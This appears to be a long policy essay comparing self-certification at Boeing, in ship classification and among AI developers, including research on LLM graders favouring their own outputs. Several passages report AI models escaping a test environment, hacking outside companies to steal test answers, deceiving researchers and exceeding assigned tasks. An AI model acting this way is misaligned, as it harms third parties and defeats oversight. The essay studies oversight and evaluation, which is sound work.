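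In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots can respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, its customers or their pilots, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

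In mid-2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. The minutes record a warning that emphasising its novelty might have "a greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to keep the name MCAS inside the company but present the software to outsiders as an addition to the Speed Trim System, which the older 737 already had. A representative who was supposed to act for the FAA agreed to this plan.

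Boeing had a lot of money at stake in how the FAA saw the changes. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, with options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

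Boeing told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had provided such information, and that describing MCAS as "an extension of Speed Trim" was technically accurate. But different FAA groups received different pieces of it, and the international reviewers concluded that this made the system's implications hard to recognise. They believed that a fully informed FAA would probably have demanded a special technical paper on MCAS, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose. FAA records list 88 such papers on the MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

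### A safety assessment for an earlier version

Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speed and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, two senior managers approved a redesign. MCAS could now activate at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. An FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign.

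The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the safety assessments were not consistently updated as MCAS changed, and that nobody had adequately reviewed the assumptions behind the design. The House committee found that Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. The chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him.

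The FAA initially retained the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one analysis and delegated its approval to Boeing. When it returned the other for corrections in January 2017, it authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. By then the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, compared with 28 of 87 in 2013. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

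### Who could have objected

Some of Boeing's representatives saw the danger. In December 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS malfunction. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative again raised the effect of faulty sensor data, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. These concerns stayed within Boeing, and at least four representatives who knew about the ten-second simulator result did not report it to the FAA.

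The pattern continued after certification. In August 2017 Boeing found that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the MAX fleet. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the fault.

The committee concedes that not all of this broke FAA rules. A representative who thought the job was only to check compliance could have done it conscientiously while the FAA remained unaware of serious risks. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations, and they may well be right. The international reviewers warned that as aircraft grow more complex, complying with every regulation does not necessarily make them safe.

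The FAA's own engineers were better placed to resist Boeing, but their managers sometimes overruled them. The committee describes two such cases, one over the MAX's rudder cables and the other over lightning protection on the Boeing 787. Taking the decision away from the manufacturer is therefore not enough if the regulator's managers are also anxious to please the manufacturer.

### Pressure on the representatives

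Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, while it was certifying the MAX. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey probably understates the problem, because people could report only the pressure they noticed. In the experiments with mock litigants and auditors, people's judgements moved towards their own side even when nobody pressured them.

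By 2015 the FAA was already pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing. To settle them, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two people in charge of its representatives "will not advocate" for the company. The ignored warnings about MCAS came six months after this agreement took effect, so the written promise of neutrality evidently did little to help the engineers under them.

In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in late 2019 and early 2020, 54% of respondents in the division that certifies aircraft thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately, and 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. But the respondents were not hostile to everyone, since 71% said their immediate manager supported safety.

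Unions that represented FAA staff warned the agency in February 2017, a month before it certified the MAX. They wrote that expecting the right finding every time from a company with a large financial incentive "contradicts human nature". They were right about the danger, though they also had an interest in the FAA hiring more of their members.

### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf. Manufacturers may not stop these people from talking to the FAA, and managers who interfere with their work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, a rule that would have required Boeing to share the simulator result. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has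 checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

The Act left the representatives on the manufacturers' payroll. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised the representatives' management in a way that reduced opportunities for interference. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and furloughs, and that senior executives and the rest of the workforce saw the company's safety culture very differently.

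The FAA also took back Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Each finished aircraft needs one of these certificates before delivery. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years, and in late September it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The alternation is partly a check on Boeing. If the FAA's inspectors find many more defects in their weeks than Boeing's staff find in theirs, the agency has reason to suspect that Boeing is too lenient.

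### The case for delegation

Delegation has coincided with a large improvement in safety. In 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in twenty years. By 2019, when the international reviewers wrote, US airlines had had only one passenger death in more than ten years. The reviewers noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and said that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety as long as the regulator stays engaged.

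The FAA would also struggle to do without delegation. It did not have enough experienced engineers to supervise Boeing's representatives, let alone replace them. If it tried to hire hundreds more, it would have to compete for them with Boeing and other manufacturers, and the new hires would gradually lose touch with the latest designs.

This is a strong argument against abolishing delegation, but the safety record is weaker evidence on whether the ODA system was wise. Better engines, training and air traffic control also helped reduce accidents, and for much of the period, representatives appointed by the FAA itself were at work. Crashes are too rare to give early warning about a new design. The worldwide average was one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, so a new aircraft twice as dangerous as the average would typically make more than a million flights before its first fatal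 crash.

### AI developers as their own examiners

AI developers have more freedom than Boeing did, because the FAA wrote the rules that Boeing's staff applied. A developer writes its own safety framework, designs and runs the tests, and decides whether the results cross its thresholds. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, points out that developers can also revise their commitments at will. According to ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases but has not specified its criteria. Outsiders therefore have little except the developer's own framework to judge a release by.

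Vague thresholds leave room for bias even when the tests are sound. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards if a model "significantly" helps novices make a pathogen, and 32% of novices succeed with the model's help compared with 20% without it. The developer can call this a 60% improvement and add the safeguards, or point out that more than two thirds of the novices still failed and release the model without the safeguards.

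Developers have also changed or narrowed their commitments when a release was near. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised the security standard it was about to apply to the model so that it no longer promised protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process the model. A month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanies its major models, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That may have been a fair description, but OpenAI itself chose the label that exempted it from writing the report, much as Boeing chose to call MCAS an addition to Speed Trim.

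A developer may have good reason to revise its framework, since the early frameworks contained promises that nobody yet knew how to keep. Anthropic published its change, which allowed critics to object. ARI proposes that a government regulator set minimum standards and never lower the margin of safety from one review to the next. This would stop developers from weakening their commitments, but a company might make fewer promises if it expected them to become permanent.

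Self-assessment can also fail because the company does not look for problems. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, recount two disclosures from July 2026. OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing at the time. The break-ins happened after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet.

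Freedman and Hadfield credit both companies for volunteering embarrassing information. They argue that no independent institution would otherwise have found the incidents, although Hugging Face had noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. Freedman runs an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, so the two are not neutral about the remedy. They also write that Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural problem was ready to fly. This is formally true, but the FAA's approval of the MAX rested largely on judgements it had delegated to Boeing.

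### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence in favour of self-assessment. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal tests and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that also attributed the decision to the company's safety standards.

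OpenAI gave up a product that people expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. This rules out the most cynical view, that a developer will approve anything it can sell.

The decision is much weaker evidence about close calls. In the worked example, a neutral certifier fails 84% of unsafe systems, and a developer that gains from passing itself still fails 77%, so seeing one unsafe model fail barely helps distinguish the two. OpenAI may also have given up less than it seems. It had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it still had a new model to sell, and business customers were unlikely to want an agent that deceived them and exceeded its instructions. A danger that customers never notice, such as skill at designing pathogens, would be a harder test of OpenAI's restraint.

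When a developer shelves one model and later releases a successor, outsiders would learn more from comparing the two sets of test results than from knowing that one model failed and the other passed. The comparison could show them whether the new model behaved better or the standard for passing had changed.

### Standards that also apply to their author

A developer that certifies others as well as itself has a further reason to favour tests that its own models will pass and its rivals' might fail. If it fails a rival's model for some behaviour, people will ask why its own model should pass with the same behaviour.

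Suppose a developer that also certifies its rivals' models would gain $20 million if a rival failed a test and lose $100 million if it failed the same test itself. It can add either a hacking test or a deception test to the standard. The rival has a 50% chance of failing each, while the developer's own model has a 5% chance of failing the hacking test and a 20% chance of failing the deception test. Adding the hacking test brings the developer an expected gain of $10 million from the rival's possible failure and an expected loss of $5 million from its own. The deception test brings the same expected gain but an expected loss of $20 million. The developer is therefore better off requiring the hacking test and leaving out the deception test, even if deception is the greater danger.

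A developer is well placed to make this choice because it tests its own models privately first. After testing GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, OpenAI knew better than anyone else which tests had found problems with the model. If it then helped to write a standard for the whole industry, readers could not tell whether it had left out a test because the test was poor or because its own models did badly on it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has left out tests to favor its own models.

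A developer that must pass its own safety test also has less reason to make that test absurdly strict for a rival. This protection is weak when the companies' products differ, as when a developer of closed models writes rules for open-weight ones.

Precedents can also make a certifier too lenient with everyone. A rival might argue that its new model is only a small update and does not need a full set of tests. A certifier that frequently updates its own models has good reason to accept this argument, because it will want to use it too.

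Aviation has had trouble with this argument too. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, and the rules for modified aircraft let Boeing meet some older requirements instead of the latest ones. The FAA excused Boeing from installing a modern crew-alerting system on the MAX, partly because of the cost, although every other Boeing airliner had one. The international reviewers found that these rules dealt well with separate changes but not with their cumulative effect. If each of twelve updates to an AI model made it 5% more dangerous, and the certifier approved each one as minor, the last version would be about 80% more dangerous than the one the certifier had fully tested.

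## Certifiers that compete for clients, and what ship classification shows

Shipowners have much more choice of certifier than Boeing, which could not take its aircraft to another American regulator if the FAA was difficult. More than fifty organisations work as classification societies, private bodies that set technical rules for ships and certify that ships meet them. The owner picks a society, pays it and can later switch to another.

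### What a classification society does

A classification society writes rules for designing, building and maintaining ships. Its surveyors examine a ship during construction and at intervals afterwards, and if the ship meets the rules, the society issues a class certificate. Owners need this certificate to get insurance, and usually to register the ship.

Most large societies also work for governments. Every merchant ship sails under a country's flag, and that flag state has to enforce international safety and pollution conventions on it. Many flag states have few surveyors of their own, so they authorise societies to inspect ships and issue certificates on their behalf. The same society may therefore write the rules for a ship's hull, check the hull and issue the state's certificates.

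Classification societies also sell advice. Lloyd's Register, the oldest of them, says it has moved "beyond compliance" to become "trusted advisers" to the industry. When a surveyor rejects a ship, the society can therefore lose a consulting client as well as a classification fee.

### The two London registers

Lloyd's Register began in a London coffee house in 1760. According to the University of Oxford's *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping*, its surveyors gave each ship's hull a letter and its equipment a number, so the best ships were "A1". The underwriters who insured ships and cargoes paid for the register through subscriptions, and builders paid nothing to have a ship listed. Nearly all of the 11 committee members were also underwriters. The society fined subscribers who showed the register to outsiders, so an owner might never see the grade that determined the ship's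 premium.

In 1797 the committee changed its rules so that a ship built in London could stay in the first class for 13 years, but an identical ship from another British port could stay for only eight. More than 40% of the new ships that year came from those other ports. Even ships built in Canada ranked above ships from those ports.

Underwriters had some reason to grade accurately, since they paid when a bad ship sank. But they could also charge a higher premium for a sound ship with a poor grade. It is hard to know which motive, if either, led to the new rule, because few of the society's records from before 1834 survive. A fire in 1838 reputedly destroyed the rest (Wilcox, Phillipson and colleagues, 2025, *The Lloyd's Register Archive*).

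Angry shipowners set up their own society and in 1799 published a rival register, known as the Red Book. The underwriters' register was known as the Green Book. In the Red Book's preface, the society called the underwriters' new rules "diametrically opposite and perfectly erroneous". Yet the Red Book also came to base a ship's time in the first class on where it was built and from what wood, from 12 years for Indian teak to four for Nova Scotian fir. The owners seem to have objected more to how the underwriters ranked the ports than to ranking them at all.

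Wilcox and colleagues found that the share of first-class ships in the Red Book, a register run by shipowners, gradually fell between 1809 and 1833, while the share in the second class rose. Shipowners might be expected to hand out top grades freely, so this is evidence against a simple race to the bottom. The evidence is weak because ships lost their first-class grade with age, so an ageing fleet could have lowered the first-class share even if grading was somewhat lenient.

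Competition damaged both books' reputations. Most ships appeared in both, and critics complained that standards varied between ports and that neither society supervised its surveyors properly. The underwriters lost an average of £500 a year for two decades. Between 1800 and 1833, the Green Book's subscribers fell from 233 to 163 and the Red Book's from 125 to 75.

The two societies merged in 1834 under a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. The merged register attracted 721 subscribers in its first year. Renewed trust was probably one reason, but the price had also dropped from ten guineas to three for most subscribers. The society forbade surveyors to invest in ships they inspected, often moved them between ports and paid them three or four times a skilled worker's wage.

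The new committee balanced three groups that had money in ships and cargoes, but sailors had no seat on it. Casualties at sea were rising, and in 1836 a parliamentary committee called for standard rules on shipbuilding.

Competition later helped when Lloyd's Register was slow to deal with iron and steam. Liverpool underwriters started a register of iron ships in 1862. Lloyd's Register refused to classify a steel-hulled ship in 1863 but began accepting steel hulls in 1867, partly because of its provincial rivals. It took control of the Liverpool register in 1885.

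### Leaving a strict society

A shipowner whose classification society demands an expensive repair may look for one that does not. This resembles ratings shopping, except that the owner can do it partway through the ship's life. *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) refers to ships "changing class to avoid carrying out necessary repairs".

Twelve leading societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), which has rules to prevent this. Under IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021), the new society must ask the old one about the ship's condition. The old society has two working days to list any overdue surveys and any "conditions of class", which are repairs or checks with a deadline. It must also make its survey records available within a month.

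The new society may not issue a certificate until someone has dealt with everything overdue. If the ship is less than 15 years old, the new society can do this itself, following the old society's specifications. If the ship is older, the old society has to do it, so the owner cannot avoid the old society's surveyors by switching. Lloyd's Register still lists this requirement in its guidance on transfers.

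These rules work best for faults that the old society has already found. An owner who expects a strict survey next year can leave before it happens. The new society must survey the ship before accepting it, but the owner may have chosen that society because its surveyors are lenient. The rules also don't apply to the dozens of societies outside IACS's quality scheme.

### The Erika and the Prestige

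In December 1999 the Erika, a tanker registered in Malta, broke in two off Brittany and polluted much of France's Atlantic coast. *France court upholds Total convictions over spill* (Juilliard, 2012) describes the ship as rusty and 25 years old. The Italian classification society RINA had certified it. According to the insurer ITIC, experts appointed by the French courts found that corrosion had made the ship's ballast tanks collapse, and that RINA should have noticed the corrosion during its 1999 surveys.

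The courts held RINA liable for negligent certification, jointly with other defendants. The Paris appeal court also found RINA guilty of the crime of causing pollution, along with the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship. France's highest court upheld most of these findings in September 2012 (IOPC Funds, *Decision ID*). The IOPC Funds, which compensate victims of tanker spills, put the damages in the case at €203.8 million, of which IOPC Funds (2019) lists €165.4 million as material damage.

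The Prestige, which the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had classed as fit to carry fuel, sank off northwestern Spain in November 2002. In *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al* (2010), a federal case in New York, Spain accused ABS of recklessness and demanded more than $1 billion. Its evidence included a fax from the ship's master warning ABS about structural problems. Block (2012), a lawyer, explains that such evidence could show negligence at most, which was not enough to prove recklessness.

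Spain lost its appeal against ABS over the Prestige wreck in 2012. The judges assumed, without deciding, that a classification society owes a duty to a country whose coast is polluted, but they found too little evidence that ABS had recklessly caused the wreck, as gCaptain's *ABS Cleared in 'Prestige' Liability Suit* reports. France also sued ABS, which claimed immunity from the French courts, but the Cour de cassation (2019) rejected its appeal.

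A classification society's liability risk therefore varies greatly with where the oil comes ashore and what the victims have to prove. Liability for negligence gives the society a reason to look for corrosion, but the penalty can come years later, as in the Erika case, which took almost 13 years.

### What European law demands of the societies

Regulation 391/2009 applies to societies that want to certify ships for EU governments. Nobody who builds, equips, repairs or operates ships commercially may control such a society. The society may not depend substantially on one company for its revenue. Neither the society nor its surveyors may work on a ship if they have business, personal or family links to the owner or operator.

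A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from controlling a certifier, but it might allow a large minority stake. Elsewhere, the regulation defines control as the possibility of "exercising decisive influence". The two shareholders whose other companies Moody's favoured owned less than a quarter of Moody's, so they might not have counted as controlling it.

The European Commission assesses each society at least every two years and may inspect ships at random. Societies must allow for these inspections in their contracts with shipowners. If a society has serious failings, the Commission can fine it up to 5% of its average turnover from the regulated work over the previous three years. For a society that earns €400 million a year from such work, the maximum would be €20 million, about a tenth of the damages in the Erika case.

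Losing EU recognition would probably cost a society far more than the fines. The Commission must withdraw recognition if a society's repeated and serious failures make it an unacceptable threat to safety, or if it tries to insure itself against the fines. Societies must also pay for an independent body that checks their quality controls, and shipping associations can only advise that body. But shipowners still choose their society and pay its fees.

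### Inspections by the countries a ship visits

Countries do not have to trust a certificate issued by a foreign ship's flag state or classification society. Under port state control, a country's inspectors can board a foreign ship in port and detain it until dangerous faults are repaired. The owner has no say in who inspects the ship.

Canada and most of Europe's maritime countries share the results of their port inspections through an agreement called the Paris MoU. In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections and detained ships in 688 of them (4.18%), according to Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). Members of the Tokyo MOU, a parallel agreement for the Asia-Pacific region, carried out 35,546 inspections that year, more than in any previous year, according to its *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

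Both organisations also publish how many detentions involved faults for which the classification society was responsible. The table gives these figures for 2023 to 2025.

| Society | Paris MoU: detentions / inspections | Rate | Tokyo MOU: detentions / inspections | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 5 / 6,270 | 0.08% | 10 / 13,009 | 0.08% |
| DNV | 26 / 18,350 | 0.14% | 29 / 22,513 | 0.13% |
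| Lloyd's Register | 25 / 11,729 | 0.21% | 26 / 15,291 | 0.17% |
| RINA | 25 / 6,878 | 0.36% | 14 / 5,876 | 0.24% |
| China Classification Society | 4 / 1,360 | 0.29% | 3 / 9,686 | 0.03% |
| International Register of Shipping | 7 / 371 | 1.9% | 19 / 760 | 2.5% |
| Phoenix Register of Shipping | 8 / 700 | 1.1% | 5 / 152 | 3.3% |
| Hellas Naval Bureau | 6 / 106 | 5.7% | 0 / 10 | too few |
| Cosmos Marine Bureau | not listed | – | 22 / 431 | 5.1% |

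The differences are large, and societies that do badly in one region tend to do badly in the other, where different inspectors board the ships. This suggests that the scores measure something real. But they do not isolate the quality of a society's work, because inspectors choose ships partly by risk, and a lenient society may attract owners whose ships were already in poor condition.

Inspectors could also favour their own country's classification society. China Classification Society's detention rate in the Asia-Pacific region, where China carries out inspections, is about a tenth of its rate in Europe. But each rate is based on only three or four detentions, and different ships trade in the two regions. European societies have slightly higher rates in Europe than in the Asia-Pacific region.

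The official grades are much less informative than the raw numbers. The Paris MoU allows a society a detention rate of 2%, plus or minus a margin for chance. With N inspections, a society gets the top grade if it has fewer than 0.02N − 0.5 − 1.645√(0.02 × 0.98 × N) detentions, and the bottom grade if it has more than 0.02N + 0.5 + 1.645√(0.02 × 0.98 × N). For DNV's 18,350 inspections, the limit for the top grade is about 335 detentions. DNV had 26, so it could have had twelve times as many and still received the top grade.

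The Paris MoU acknowledges part of this problem. It reports "a measurable decline in the quality" of some classification societies, though the decline has not yet changed any grades. It plans to introduce a new method in July 2027, and the Tokyo MOU plans to follow in January 2028.

### Whether published results discipline the societies

Published detention rates can hurt a lenient society. The Commission must consider Paris MoU data when it sets the criteria for judging a society's safety record, so a bad record can eventually threaten the society's recognition. Insurers and companies that charter ships can read the same figures.

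Lenient classification societies have not taken over the market in European waters. Societies with the top grade accounted for about 93% of the inspections in the Paris MoU's three-year table, and only 0.24% of those inspections led to a detention for which the society was responsible. The other societies had 7% of the inspections but 46% of such detentions. This is encouraging, but EU recognition, insurers' demands and the risk of lawsuits may explain it just as well as published scores do.

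*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* relays the Tokyo MOU's stronger claim that a falling casualty rate, strongly correlated with the detention rate, proves that inspections have helped eliminate substandard ships. The correlation is some evidence of this but not proof, since newer ships would reduce both rates even if inspections did nothing. The trend also differs by region, with the detention rate falling from 4.3% to 3.5% in the Asia-Pacific region from 2023 to 2025 but rising from 3.8% to 4.2% under the Paris MoU.

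Some ships avoid these inspections. The Paris MoU warns of ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without entering a port, and of others that sail under false flags or carry fraudulent certificates. Port inspections put little pressure on owners who already operate outside the regulatory system.

### What competing AI certifiers could borrow

The independent verification organisations in the proposed MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts could end up competing for AI developers' business. One clear advantage would be that a developer refused by a certifier with ties to its rival could apply to another. Hydrolevel had no such option when the boiler society's letter turned customers against its product.

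But a developer could also switch certifiers after a fair refusal. A regulator could make this harder by requiring certifiers to exchange their files, and by forbidding a second certifier to pass a model until the first one's open findings were resolved. For AI, the shipping rules should be changed so that a neutral body settles disputed findings. If the developer had to satisfy the first certifier before leaving, a certifier with ties to a competitor could delay a good model indefinitely.

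Governments could also copy port state control by testing a random sample of certified models and publishing the failures, grouped by certifier. This would expose lenient certifiers. The regulator would also have to retest some refused models to catch certifiers that unfairly refuse them.

The small number of models is a harder problem to fix. Suppose each certifier had 60 models retested over three years and the regulator used the Paris MoU's formula. A certifier would get the bottom grade only after four failures. If 5% of its certified models were bad enough to fail, two and a half times the allowed rate, it would still have about a 65% chance of avoiding that grade.

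Catastrophes would give even less warning that a certifier was careless. If each model that a careless certifier passed had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 94% chance that none of its first 60 models caused one. A careful certifier whose models were ten times safer would most likely have the same record.

Port inspectors largely avoid this difficulty by counting smaller faults instead of waiting for shipwrecks. Under the Paris MoU they found 51,797 deficiencies in 2025, about three per inspection, including many defective fire doors. AI inspectors could likewise count safeguards that fail under a common jailbreak, or dangerous abilities that the certifier missed. But centuries of wrecks have shown which faults sink ships, while nobody yet knows which small faults in AI systems predict a catastrophe. A certifier could therefore have a good record on every fault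 that inspectors count and still pass a model that causes a catastrophe.

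## When the developer's own model does the grading

A model grader, an AI model that marks other models' answers, may score its own developer's models too generously. A certifier that relies on those scores passes on the bias, even if it is otherwise independent. Researchers have measured this favouritism many times since 2024, and their estimates range from no favouritism to a twentyfold difference in error rates, depending on the grader, the task and the method.

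### From a test prompt to a score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model gives safe medical advice. It sends the model a test prompt in which a user describes chest pain and asks whether to wait until Monday to see a doctor. The evaluator then gives the grader the prompt, the model's answer and a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "tells the user to call an ambulance" and "claims that the pain is harmless". The grader marks each criterion as met or not met. Meeting the first might add five points, and meeting the second might subtract five. The evaluator totals each answer's points and averages the totals over many prompts. In other tests, the grader gives the whole answer one mark or picks the better of two answers.

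Auditing tools automate the questioning as well. Petri, which Anthropic released publicly in October 2025, starts from a "seed", a plain-language description of a situation to test. An auditor model plans the conversation, plays the user and simulates any software tools. The tested model responds over many turns, and a judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception and flattery. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that writes many scenarios about a single behaviour and reports how often the judge scores that behaviour at 7 or more out of 10.

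### Where the developer's choices enter

The developer of such a tool influences the results at every stage, often without meaning to. For example, the choice of auditor affects how bad the tested model looks. Gupta and colleagues gave some models hidden instructions to behave oddly and measured how much higher they scored than the normal versions. For one trait, an increasingly peppy tone, the gap was about six points with most auditors but only one point with GPT-5. An evaluator that used only GPT-5 as its auditor would have thought the trait was almost absent.

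The rubric limits what the grader can report. *Distill to Detect* (2026), a study of hidden preferences that researchers had planted in models, used Petri as one of its detectors. According to the paper, Petri's 111 default seeds and 38 scoring categories target misaligned behaviour, so they under-report odd preferences of other kinds. The researchers had to replace both the seeds and the scoring.

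Developers also tend to refine a tool on their own models. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 possible judges with these labels. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The researchers acknowledge that these two probably did best partly because they had improved the prompts by studying these models' mistakes. An evaluator that sensibly picked the most accurate judge would therefore pick a model that the developer had used to refine the tool.

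Anthropic used Bloom to compare models from six developers on four kinds of bad behaviour, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the evaluator. Anthropic's models did best overall. They may well have deserved that result, but readers can't tell from the chart alone.

### Telling favouritism from quality

A grader shows self-preference when it scores its own model's answers higher than equally good answers from other models. A high score for its own answers doesn't prove self-preference, because those answers may be better. To check, evaluators usually have people or an objective test score the same answers. In this hypothetical example, the scores are out of 100.

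| Answers from | Human score | Grader's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's own model | 70 | 82 | +12 |
| A rival's model | 60 | 64 | +4 |

The grader scores itself 18 points above the rival, but the gap in the human scores is only ten points. Compared with the human scores, it rates the rival four points too high and itself 12 points too high, so general leniency explains four of those 12 points and self-preference explains the other eight.

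*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a regression. In its simplest form, the grader's score equals β times the human score, plus a bonus γ if the answer is the grader's own. The factor β allows for graders whose scores are more or less spread out than people's. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, the grader gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to another answer when people score both at 0.5.

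A model's bias towards its own work is easy to misjudge without comparing its grades with those of other graders. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), GPT-5.2 checked solutions to science problems for shortcuts in the reasoning. It was harsher on its own solutions than graders from Anthropic and Google were, flagging 35.3% of them while those graders flagged only 21.6%. GPT-5.2's grades alone would have suggested mild leniency towards itself, because it flagged 41.9% of other models' solutions.

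Researchers had noticed self-preference before 2024, but much of the later work builds on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). In it, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between summaries without being told who wrote them. The models favoured their own. When two models compared the same pairs of summaries, their average preferences for their own work added up to more than 100%, so at least one had to be biased.

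GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of people and other models with 73.5% accuracy. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, and the better a model became at this, the more it favoured itself. They suspect that recognition causes the favouritism, but say the correlation does not prove it. They stress that "self" here does not mean a model has any notion of itself.

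When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time. Later studies usually run each comparison in both orders.

### How much of the preference is deserved

Spiliopoulou and colleagues had people score more than 5,000 answers from nine models, which then graded the same answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of related models, even after the researchers controlled for the answers' quality. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and a small Llama model underrated its own answers. The researchers work for Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, so the finding about Claude went against their employer's interest. However, the human scores were an imperfect measure of quality because the raters agreed only weakly on several of the criteria.

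*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers, so it didn't have to rely on human opinion. Models that solved more problems were also better graders, and when strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right to. In mathematics, when only one of two answers was correct, the largest Qwen model was right about 97% of the times it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

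These two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose that in 100 such disagreements the grader's own answer is right in 95 and wrong in five. If it picks its own answer in 93 of the 95 and four of the five, 96% of those picks are correct, but it has rejected four of its rival's five correct answers. A developer's strongest model may therefore be the best grader on average but a poor one in the rare cases where a rival has done better.

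Even this may overstate the favouritism. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is correct, and will then sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted only the extra preference for the grader's own mistake as bias. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers.

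When four earlier experiments were repeated, the grader's uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half the results lost statistical significance. But on one set of general questions, the remaining bias rose with model size, from about zero for the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models to 11.9 percentage points for a model with 32 billion parameters, which is probably much smaller than the model a certifier would use.

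Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied 12 graders, including newer ones, and compared the errors each made when grading its own failures and those of other models. In a programming test, the graders judged whether code would pass certain checks, and the researchers ran the code to get the correct answers. GPT-5 judged 97% of the checks correctly, but it was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed check in its own code as in code from unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.83 for the largest Qwen model, which was less likely to make this error on its own code.

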